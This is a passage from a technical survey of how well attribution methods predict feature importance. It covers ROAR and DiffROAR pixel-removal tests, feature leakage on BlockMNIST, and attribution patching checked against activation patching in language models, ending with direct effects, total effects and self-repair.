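| VarGrad | 53.4% | 10.4% |

Pixels from either end of the gradient ranking gave higher accuracy than random pixels. The top end holds the largest positive gradients and the bottom end the largest negative ones, so pixels with large gradients of either sign seem to be more useful than average. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the two halves of the ranking gave accuracies of 72.0% and 71.0%, against 69% for a random half, even though a split at the middle separates pixels mostly by sign. The pattern of removed pixels may itself reveal the class to a network that trains on it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) credits Rong and colleagues with identifying this leak.

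The methods in the last two rows of the table, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did well. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over 15 noisy copies of an image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the copies. Removing the pixels they ranked highest eliminated most of the network's accuracy. But keeping only the top 10% of pixels was no more useful than keeping a random 10%, and for VarGrad it was much less useful. That would be hard to explain if the rankings simply put the most informative pixels first.

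### The shape of the gaps

Song and colleagues suggest that this happens because scattered gaps leave a coarse picture of the whole image, while a compact gap can hide an entire object. They compared two ways of deleting pixels that use no information about the network, on photographs of 200 bird species. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they deleted a random half of the pixels and 28% when they deleted one random rectangle covering half of the image. At 90% deletion, the figures were 62% and 5%. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects.

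Blurring an attribution map makes the gaps left by removing its highly scored pixels more compact, but it can't add information about the network because it uses only the map. In the 2026 workshop version of their paper, Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods on three image collections. Scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later test meant to correct some of ROAR's faults. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported early signs of this on small photographs. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP did badly there, since removing their top 70% of pixels didn't reduce accuracy. The methods with smooth maps did well, and smoothing another method's map made it score as well as the best.

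Song and colleagues also give an example with two pixels, in which the label depends only on the first pixel and an attribution method marks whichever pixel the network uses. Replacing the method's map with one that always marks the first pixel improves the ROAR score, even though the new map contains no information about any network. ROAR therefore partly rewards a method for finding what is informative in the data, whether or not the network has learned to use it.

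The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the 2018 results is therefore less impressive than it looked, and some of the poor results may come from scattered masks instead of bad attributions. Song and colleagues used ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, which are similar to the network that Hooker and colleagues tested. Their experiments revise the older findings but don't extend them to current large models.

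### Do larger gradients mark more relevant pixels?

The most direct test of the magnitude assumption for gradients came from Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. The assumption they tested concerns single images: pixels with larger gradients, whatever their sign, are more relevant to the model's prediction than pixels with smaller ones. ROAR looks only at what happens when the top of the ranking is gone, so they designed a score that compares the top with the bottom:

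$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k).$$

Here $\text{Acc}(\text{top } k)$ is the accuracy of a new network trained and tested on images that keep only the top-ranked fraction $k$ of the pixels, with the rest set to zero. The second term is the corresponding accuracy for the bottom-ranked pixels. A positive score supports the assumption, a negative score contradicts it, and a random ranking scores zero on average. In the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues, the signed gradient scores 0.9 points and SmoothGrad-Squared scores 52 points at $k = 10\%$.

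Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, averaging each score over five runs. Adversarial training makes the small change to each training image that most misleads the network, and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and much higher |
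| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most $k$ | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| Photographs in ten groups (ImageNet-10) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

The differences are often large. On house numbers with $k = 10\%$, adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than ordinary ones. One adversarially trained network was about 40 points more accurate with only the top 5% of pixels kept than with only the bottom 5% kept. Allowing larger alterations during adversarial training raised the scores on all four datasets. For three other image architectures (DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11), ordinary training gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1 points at $k = 20\%$, while adversarial training gave about 15. The ranking was therefore clearly reversed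 in only one of these three ordinary networks and was close to uninformative in the other two.

The pattern stayed the same with different retraining settings, with random noise instead of zeros in the gaps, and with gradients of the training loss instead of the class score. Without retraining, the ResNets behaved as before, but the assumption now held for the simpler networks under ordinary training as well. This exception matters because only the version without retraining runs the original network, even though the altered images are unfamiliar to it. Dropping the gradient's sign also had a different effect from the one Hooker and colleagues found. On small photographs with $k$ below 50%, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored better when the ranking used the signs of both the gradient and the pixel's value.

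Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness, the assumption that the new networks learn the same features as the old one. Song and colleagues did not test DiffROAR, but the shape of the gaps could affect it too, since the top-ranked pixels may be more or less scattered than the bottom-ranked ones. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) later used the score, which required training a 34-layer network for 150 passes through the data for each set of masked images.

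### A digit and an empty block

To avoid relying on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues built images in which they knew where the class information was. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same drawing of a square with two diagonals. Networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and blanking out the null block almost never changed the predicted class.

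Ordinary networks still had large gradients in both blocks, while adversarially trained networks had large gradients only around the digit. The same difference appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks the places where other images have their digits. They tested this by fixing the digit at the top in every image. Ordinary networks trained on these images had large gradients only in the top block, as expected if leakage is the cause. Their accuracy fell to about 55%, barely above chance, when the digit appeared in the bottom block instead, which shows that they had also learned to ignore that block.

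Whether leakage makes the gradient wrong depends on which effect we want to measure. A gradient measures the effect of a small change to the input, and changing the null block slightly towards the shape of a digit probably does change the output of a network that looks for digits in both places. Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight, but point out that a user who sees the null block highlighted will think the prediction depended on it.

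The null block may also affect the output more than the unchanged predictions suggest. Shah and colleagues found leakage in five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion. Occlusion scores a patch by covering it and measuring the change in the output. Since it gave high scores in the null block, covering part of the drawing there evidently changed the class scores, even though blanking the entire block rarely changed the top-ranked class.

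### A theorem about leakage

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of these images. Each input consists of $d$ blocks of numbers. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The others contain only a little noise. The network has a single hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it produces a maximum-margin classifier, one that makes its weakest correct prediction as strong as possible. Shah and colleagues prove that at least one such classifier has a gradient that, at every input, is the same size in all the blocks of the first half and zero in the second half. The gradient therefore separates the blocks that can contain the signal from those that can't, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a given input.

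The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise, so every input is zero except for a single +1 or −1 among the first five numbers. A model that solves this task is

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5.$$

When $x_3 = 1$, the gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers. Setting $x_3$ to zero changes the output by 1, but setting any of the other four to zero doesn't change the output, because they are already zero. The theorem only establishes that such a classifier exists, but when Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data, the gradients followed the same pattern. With adversarial training, the gradient was large only for the number that held the signal.

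In this small case, gradient times input solves the problem by scoring $x_3$ at 1 and everything else at zero. This fails on BlockMNIST, where the null block contains bright lines instead of zeros. Averaging over inputs also solves the small case. The mean absolute gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, the average effect of removing one of them is 0.2, and both are zero for the rest, so the gradient ranks the numbers correctly. Leakage distorts a ranking over the whole dataset much less than it distorts a single explanation.

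In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) reduced leakage on BlockMNIST without adversarial training. During training, they penalised sharp changes in a total over all the class scores. Penalising the gradient itself left more leakage in their comparison.

### Deleting words by their average LIME score

These image tests all rank pixels separately for each image, but van der Linden and colleagues tested scores averaged across documents. LIME's own averaging rule did poorly, which bears directly on mean absolute attributions. LIME's rule takes the square root of the sum of a word's absolute attributions, while the mean absolute attribution divides that sum by the number of documents. Both methods therefore rank words in the same order.

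Ranking words by their summed attributions can go wrong because it favors words that occur often. Suppose "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in each of 900 reviews, and "awful" has an attribution of 0.5 in each of 10. The sums are 9 and 5, so "the" ranks first. If we instead average each word's attribution over only the reviews that contain it, the averages are 0.01 and 0.5, so "awful" ranks first.

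van der Linden and colleagues tested the rankings on 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews, with a classifier that was right 85% of the time, and on about 20,000 newsgroup posts in 20 classes, with a classifier that was right about 75% of the time. From each text $x$ they deleted the words that ranked highest overall, up to 20 words per sentence or 50 per post. Writing $x^{k}$ for the text after $k$ deletions, the score of a ranking is

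$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(f(x)-f(x^{k})\big),$$

averaged over the test set, where $f$ is the probability of the class that the model first predicted. Averaging over occurrences did best on the reviews. On the newsgroup posts, the best rule was the one that lowers the scores of words whose attributions are spread over many classes.

The test measures how much a word matters in the texts that contain it, regardless of how common the word is. The mean absolute attribution is suited to finding the word whose deletion from every text would change the predictions most in total. In the invented example, that word may be "the". The test also counts only falls in probability, while all three rankings ignore signs. Deleting a word that counted against the predicted class raises the probability and so lowers the ranking's score, however large the effect. The result therefore shows only that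 mean absolute attributions can be a bad guide to the effect of deleting a word where it occurs.

### Removing the largest attention weight

Many text classifiers of the same period contained an attention layer, which gives each word or sentence a nonnegative weight, with the weights summing to 1. The layer multiplies the internal representation of each word or sentence by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers often read the weights as importance scores, although nobody designed them as attributions.

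In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) checked this reading on classifiers of question topics and of film, product and business reviews. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and compared the new output with the original. They then repeated this with a randomly chosen weight. The rescaling keeps the layer's output within its usual range, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs without retraining.

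Removing the largest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing the random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In models that used attention over sentences, removing the largest weight changed the predicted class but removing the random one didn't in 8% to 12% of cases, depending on the dataset. The reverse happened in 1% to 3% of cases, and neither removal changed the class in 84% to 90%. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is because several sentences in a text often point to the same class.

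A short calculation shows another reason why a large weight can have little effect. Let $\alpha_i$ be the weight of item $i$ and $v_i$ the amount its representation would contribute to a class score at full weight, so that the score is $s = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. Removing item $i$ and rescaling the rest changes the score by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(s - v_i).$$

This expression depends on a sentence's value as well as its weight. If three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 1, 3 and −2, the score is 1. Removing the first sentence changes nothing, because its value equals the score, while removing the third raises the score by 0.75.

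Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights one after another until the predicted class changed, and counted the removals. They compared removing weights in order of size with removing them in order of the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences before the attention layer, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of gradient and weight often did slightly better than ordering by gradient alone. In 14 of 24 models, however, removing only the item with the largest gradient changed the class less often than removing only the item with the largest attention weight.

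When a recurrent network had first mixed information from across the text, researchers often had to remove a large share of the attention weights before the class changed, probably because the network had spread the information over many positions. In models without this mixing, far fewer removals were enough, and attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. All of these effects concern the representations that enter the attention layer. After mixing, a representation no longer stands for one word, so a large effect at one position doesn't mean that the word there was important.

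The wider debate reached a similar conclusion. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that attention is interpretable in some settings and not in others. A review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes evidence that attention weights agree with other importance measures on tasks that compare two texts, but do not explain predictions faithfully on single-text tasks, the kind Serrano and Smith studied. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly argues that attention weights in transformers (the architecture behind current language models) can suggest what a component does, but researchers have to switch the component off to find out whether it matters.

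## Gradient estimates tested against direct intervention in language models

Researchers can measure the effect of a component inside a language model by changing it and letting the rest of the model run as usual. They can then compare that effect with the gradient-based attribution meant to predict it, without retraining the model. The features here are internal components such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and neurons, which process the information at one position.

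### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in a controlled way. In a common test, indirect object identification, the first prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The second prompt replaces one of the names. A researcher measures the effect of one component in four steps.

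1. Run the model on the first prompt and record a score $M$, such as the log-probability of "Mary".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and save the component's activation.
3. Run the first prompt again with the saved activation in place of the component's own, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the first score from the new one.

If the activation is $a$ on the first prompt and $a+\delta$ on the second, the effect is

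$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

Direct intervention requires a separate run of the model for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model. They count each neuron separately at each token position.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to every activation on the first prompt, and the estimate multiplies this slope by the change in the activation:

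$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

The attribution and the intervention both use the second prompt as the baseline, so the two numbers should agree whenever the score changes linearly with the activation.

Gradient estimates and direct interventions can rank components differently when the output responds nonlinearly to a component's activation. Suppose two components both have an activation of 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, so $a=0$ and $\delta=1$.

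| Score as a function of the activation | Slope at 0 | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = a - 0.4a^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $M = 0.8a$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first component has the larger attribution but the smaller effect. When patching goes in the opposite direction, from 1 to 0, the first component has an estimated effect of −0.2 and a true effect of −0.6, and the second has an estimated and true effect of −0.8. The estimates now rank the two components correctly, even though the first estimate is only a third of the true effect.

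### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections between components, instead of the components themselves, to find the small set of connections, called a circuit, that a model uses for a task. For a small model that completes Python documentation, they plotted the connections' measured effects against estimates averaged over prompts. The correlation was weak, with an R-squared of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

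The slope doesn't show that the estimates are generally double the measured effects, though. A slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is the square root of 0.27, or 0.52, so a slope near one half means the measured effects and the estimates must have almost the same spread. Scattered errors are enough to produce such a slope. Syed and colleagues found that the most exaggerated estimates occurred because the score curved as they moved the activation gradually from one prompt's value to the other's, as in the first row of the table above.

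Despite the weak correlation, ranking connections by their estimates recovered circuits that researchers had already mapped by hand. The ranking did better on two of three tasks than an established method that removes connections using activation patching. Recovering a circuit only requires the important connections to score higher than the rest, so the estimates can often be wrong in size without changing the result. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-mapped circuits are imperfect.

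They point out that every estimate is useless if the score measures how far the output has moved from the original output. That score is at its minimum before any patching, so all the slopes are zero and every component gets an attribution of zero, whatever its effect.

Kramár and colleagues identified two more ways a large effect can be underestimated. The first occurs when attention is saturated, meaning a head already gives nearly all its weight to one position. For example, if patching lowers that position's score from 6 to −2 relative to the alternative, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.02. To correct for this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

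The second problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. A component can raise the score directly by 10 and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

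They tested these changes on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less compute than the alternatives they tried, and the two changes reduced the number it missed. They evaluated only how the method ranked components, not how close its estimates came to the true effect sizes. They also did not count components whose effects were overestimated, which a researcher would discover by patching the highest-ranked components.

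### Splitting the error into parts

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) set out to predict when an estimate will be wrong. They write the true effect as

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi.$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. In the second, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation changes. The last term, $\Phi$, is the remainder. Its size is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the curvature changes between the original and new activations. The remainder therefore shrinks faster than the second term as the change in the activation gets smaller.

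Their reliability score compares the second term with the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

In the worked example, the second derivative of $a-0.4a^2$ is −0.8, so the second term is −0.4 and the reliability score is 0.4. The other component has no curvature and scores 0. Zhang and Wang recommend flagging components that score above 0.3, which here means only the first. Adding the second term to the first component's estimate gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is the exact effect and puts the two components in the right order.

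The correction is exact here because the curve is a parabola, but for other curves it can make the estimate worse. For example, if $M = 1-e^{-3a}$ and $a$ again moves from 0 to 1, the true effect is 0.95 and the slope at 0 gives an estimate of 3. The correction adds −4.5, which makes the estimate −1.5. This is further from the true effect and has the wrong sign. Splitting the move into five equal steps, and recalculating the slope and curvature at each, gives 0.88. Zhang and Wang prove that the upper bound on the remaining error falls with the inverse square of the number of steps.

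On Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components tested, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones, as calculated from these figures. The score is therefore more reliable for ruling out large errors than for identifying them.

### Errors on three tasks

Zhang and Wang tested models with up to 9 billion parameters from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Besides indirect object identification, they used factual completion and Greater-Than, in which the model reads the year a war began and has to pick a later year in the same century for its end. For factual completion and Greater-Than, the second prompt was the same as the first except that one token was replaced with a random one.

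Their main measure is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching had errors from 7% to 69%. The table shows nine of these combinations. Its last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between the estimates and the true effects over all attention heads, where Zhang and Wang report it.

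| Model and task | Estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Rank correlation of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, factual | 69% | 66% | 64% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 52% | 43% | 41% | 0.72 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44% | 34% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 36% | 26% | 21% | 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 47% | 18% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 20% | 8% | 4% | 0.41 |
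| GPT-2, indirect object | 18% | 12% | 3% | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 17% | 9% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7% | 0.6% | – | – |

The one-step correction lowered the error everywhere except on indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, where it overshot as in the exponential example. The lowest figure deserves less weight than the others because Greater-Than needs each two-digit number to be a single token, and Gemma's tokeniser splits such numbers.

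The largest errors, on factual completion, barely improved even with five steps, and curvature may not be the only cause. When a single component changes, completeness means that integrated gradients must approach its exact effect as the steps get smaller. With ten steps, the error on factual completion in Pythia-410M was still 64%. On indirect object identification in the same model, the error was 17% with ten steps and 18% with 35. Curvature can't easily explain an error that doesn't shrink with smaller steps. Some of the error may come from another mismatch between the estimates and the measurements, such as numerical precision or differences in which activations changed.

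### Which components have the worst estimates

The error also depends on the kind of component. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found these median relative errors.

| Component | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Output of an attention head | 4% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35% |
| Residual stream | 45% |

The activation function is the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. The residual stream is the running total that every layer adds its output to. Most attention heads have little effect on a task, so the median error over all heads can be small even when the estimates for the most important heads are poor.

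Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network downstream of a component, not from the component's own curvature. They found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates using only the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

For neurons, by contrast, the activation function seems to cause most of the error in the table, even if its curvature at the starting point is a poor predictor of the error's size. The error drops from 35% to 4% when researchers patch a neuron just after its activation function instead of just before it, although the network downstream is the same in both cases. In Pythia-2.8B, it drops from 35% to 6%. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to patch neurons after the activation function because the response there is closer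 to linear.

The poor estimates for the residual stream are also difficult to explain. One possible cause was layer normalisation, which rescales activations throughout a transformer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 models, but attribution patching did not become more accurate.

Other rules for passing credit backwards through the network can predict the effects of interventions much better than the gradient does. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient in attribution patching with relevance propagation, which divides the output among earlier components by fixed rules for each kind of layer. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching for the outputs of whole neuron layers was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.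 Both methods used the same number of runs.

### Errors in order

The table of tasks shows that the error in estimated effect size is a poor predictor of how accurately the estimates rank the heads. Gemma-2-2B has the highest rank correlation, 0.72, on factual completion, where its size error is 52%, while Pythia-410M has the lowest, 0.35, on indirect object identification, where its size error is 22%. One of these measures covers only the five strongest heads, and the other covers all of them.

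Kendall's rank correlation is based on the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order. A value of 0.35 means that the estimates order about 68% of pairs of heads correctly, and 0.72 means about 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and Wang computed these correlations from the average size of each head's estimate over many prompts, so the correlations directly test the magnitude assumption for averaged scores. The assumption holds for most pairs of heads but fails for a substantial minority.

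The one-step correction hardly changed these values, improving them by at most 0.015 even where it halved the errors in estimated effect size. Its benefit for ranking came near the top of the list. In GPT-2, 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects on indirect object identification were already in the top 20 by uncorrected estimate, and the correction added the remaining one.

The gradient estimate greatly understates the effect of one head in the fifth layer of GPT-2, which detects repeated names and is part of the known circuit for the task. The head's true effect over 50 prompts is 0.765, the 7th largest of 144 heads, but its estimate is 0.174, which ranks 27th. A researcher who investigated only the top 20 heads by estimate would miss it. Its reliability score is 1.32, far above the threshold. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, and the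 rank to 12th.

On single prompts, the top of the list can be much less accurate. For Greater-Than in GPT-2, the five heads with the largest estimates included, on average, 70% of the five with the largest true effects. For the top ten, the overlap was 52%. The five-step correction raised these figures to 83% and 59%.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports still weaker agreement on one task in small transformers with 20 components. Averaged over ten training runs, the rank correlation between the size of a component's gradient and the effect of ablating it was 0.72 for models that reverse a sequence and 0.27 for models that sort one. In one run, the correlation for sorting was −0.18. But unlike an attribution patching estimate, the size of a gradient doesn't account for how far the intervention moves the activation, so some of the disagreement would arise even in a linear model.

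### A few exact measurements

Zhang and Wang's correction can be slow to calculate. They can calculate it for all components together, but the result then includes interactions between them. Suppose $M=a_1a_2$ and both activations move from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone has no effect, and the uncorrected estimates are correctly zero, but the joint calculation adds 0.5 to each. Calculating the correction separately for each component avoids this. However, in one later timing test on a language model with 8 billion parameters, one such calculation took about as long as 15 exact measurements, so patching the component would have been quicker.

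That timing comes from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which uses activation patching to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, the method measures 64 neurons that represent the full range of estimates in a layer. It adds the median of their errors to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron. It then measures another 192 neurons, choosing those with the largest estimates.

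In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the new method's average error was 17% to 26% lower than when Zhang and colleagues used the same computing time only to measure the largest estimates. It was also lower in two Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters. These gains reduce an error that was already small. In a comparison on Gemma, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.4% to 1.8% of the total size of the effects, and the new method lowered this to 0.7% to 1.2%.

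Adding the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron preserves their order from most negative to most positive but can change their order by absolute size. For example, adding −0.1 turns estimates of 0.5 and −0.45 into 0.4 and −0.55, so the second becomes the larger in absolute size. In practice, both ways of using the measurements found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, and the method mainly improves the estimated sizes of the effects.

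Zhang and colleagues correct averages over many prompts by using each attention head's past errors, which tend to recur. When they split 50 prompts into halves, the heads' errors in the two halves had correlations of 0.57 to 0.81. They then averaged each head's errors over the prompts where they had measured that head, and added the result to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% and 79% in two Qwen models, although they had measured fewer than a fifth of the heads.

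On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. A correction helps a head only if it has the same sign as the head's average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues gave priority to measurements with the largest estimates, so each head's errors were measured on prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Those errors may not have represented its errors on other prompts. The corrected averages also did not clearly improve identification of the ten heads with the largest effects.

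### Two robot-control models

Attribution patching can work well in one model and fail in another of the same general kind. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the instruction. They then patched the layers that generate the movements and measured the change in the model's error against a recorded demonstration.

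| Model | Correlation of sizes (Pearson) | Rank correlation (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Neither correlation for π0.5 differs significantly from zero. The estimates were generally too small, and they failed most clearly for reversed directions. At four layers, attribution patching predicted effects close to zero, while activation patching found large negative ones. Without the reversed directions, the rank correlation rose to 0.251 but was still not significant, and the correlation of sizes barely changed. A few reversed signs therefore explain only part of the failure.

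Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear responses build up over the layers between the patch and the output. The two models differ in how language reaches the layers that generate movements, but also in many other ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. The results combine many moments from recorded robot tasks, so averaging did not make the estimates for π0.5 accurate.

### What averaging over prompts changes

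Averaging helps when an estimate fails on some prompts and not on others. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation between direct and indirect effects depended heavily on the pair of prompts. Attribution patching often gave a reasonable estimate on one pair for a component it had missed on another, so their fix for cancellation made less difference to averaged estimates.

Random errors don't cancel when researchers average the absolute values of attributions, as they usually do. Suppose one component has no effect, but its estimate is 0.2 on half of the prompts and −0.2 on the other half. Another has an effect of 0.1 on every prompt, and its estimates are exact. The mean absolute attributions are 0.2 and 0.1, so the component with no effect ranks higher, and adding more prompts doesn't correct the order. Keeping the signs would give the correct means of 0 and 0.1, but it would also cancel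 real effects that have opposite signs on different prompts.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average effect, so positive and negative effects can cancel. But they rank components by the average absolute value of their estimates, so the ranking could be wrong even if the estimate for every prompt were exact. They also note that their definition gives little weight to components whose effects are large but rare, such as one that responds to a single name.

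Averaging over prompts cannot remove an error that recurs on every prompt. If the curve $a-0.4a^2$ applies on every prompt, the first component in the worked example always has the higher score, 1 against 0.8, but the smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues measured recurring errors of this kind, and most of the error left after averaging had the same sign across heads. If every head's estimate were off by the same amount in the same direction, heads with effects of the same sign would stay in order. In one of Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 examples, however, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and errors that uneven can move a component far up or down the ranking.

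Patching the top-ranked components reveals which ones the estimates overrate, but not which ones they rank too low. To check for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the average effect of groups with and without a given component. If the effects of components roughly add up, this comparison gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the ranking could have missed. Testing more groups tightens the limit, and averaging over many prompts greatly reduces the compute needed relative to patching every component on every prompt.

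## Scores for components and learned features in language models

Attribution patching accounts for how a change in a component affects all the later layers, but it approximates their response as linear. A simpler score leaves out the later layers and measures only what the component itself adds to the model's output. Researchers can calculate this direct contribution without a backward pass. However, removing a component with a large direct contribution may change the output very little, because the later layers can compensate for its absence.

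### Direct and total effects

Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the final total. If researchers hold the last normalisation step fixed, a token's score is a sum with one term per layer:

$$s = \sum_l \frac{w\cdot o_l}{\sigma}.$$

Here $o_l$ is the output of layer $l$, $w$ is the direction that raises the token's score, and $\sigma$ is the normalisation factor. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects of removing a layer's output. The direct effect is the change in the score when every other layer's output stays the same, which is the layer's own term in the sum. The total effect is the change when all later layers recompute their outputs.

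The two effects can rank components in opposite orders even if everything is linear. Suppose a later layer subtracts 80% of component A's contribution and adds 30 times component C's, while no later layer responds to component B.

| Component | Direct effect | Response of later layers | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.1 | +3 | 3.1 |

Attribution patching would give all three total effects exactly, because it calculates the slope through the later layers. The direct effects are also exact, but they measure something else, so more precise calculation would not correct the ranking.

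McGrath and colleagues measured the direct and total effects of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They removed a layer's output by replacing it with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers that use its output. When a middle layer was removed, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late neuron layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less.

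The response of later layers varied a great deal with a component's depth. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, while the last layers had mostly direct effects because few layers follow them. Ranking components by direct effect therefore tends to put late ones too high and early ones too low. If later layers had instead made up for 70% of every component's contribution, the total effects would have been smaller than the direct effects but in the same order.

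*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation for individual attention heads as the gap between the two effects. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that removing a component releases opposition that was already there, as with component A in the table, rather than switching other components on, as the name "self-repair" suggests.

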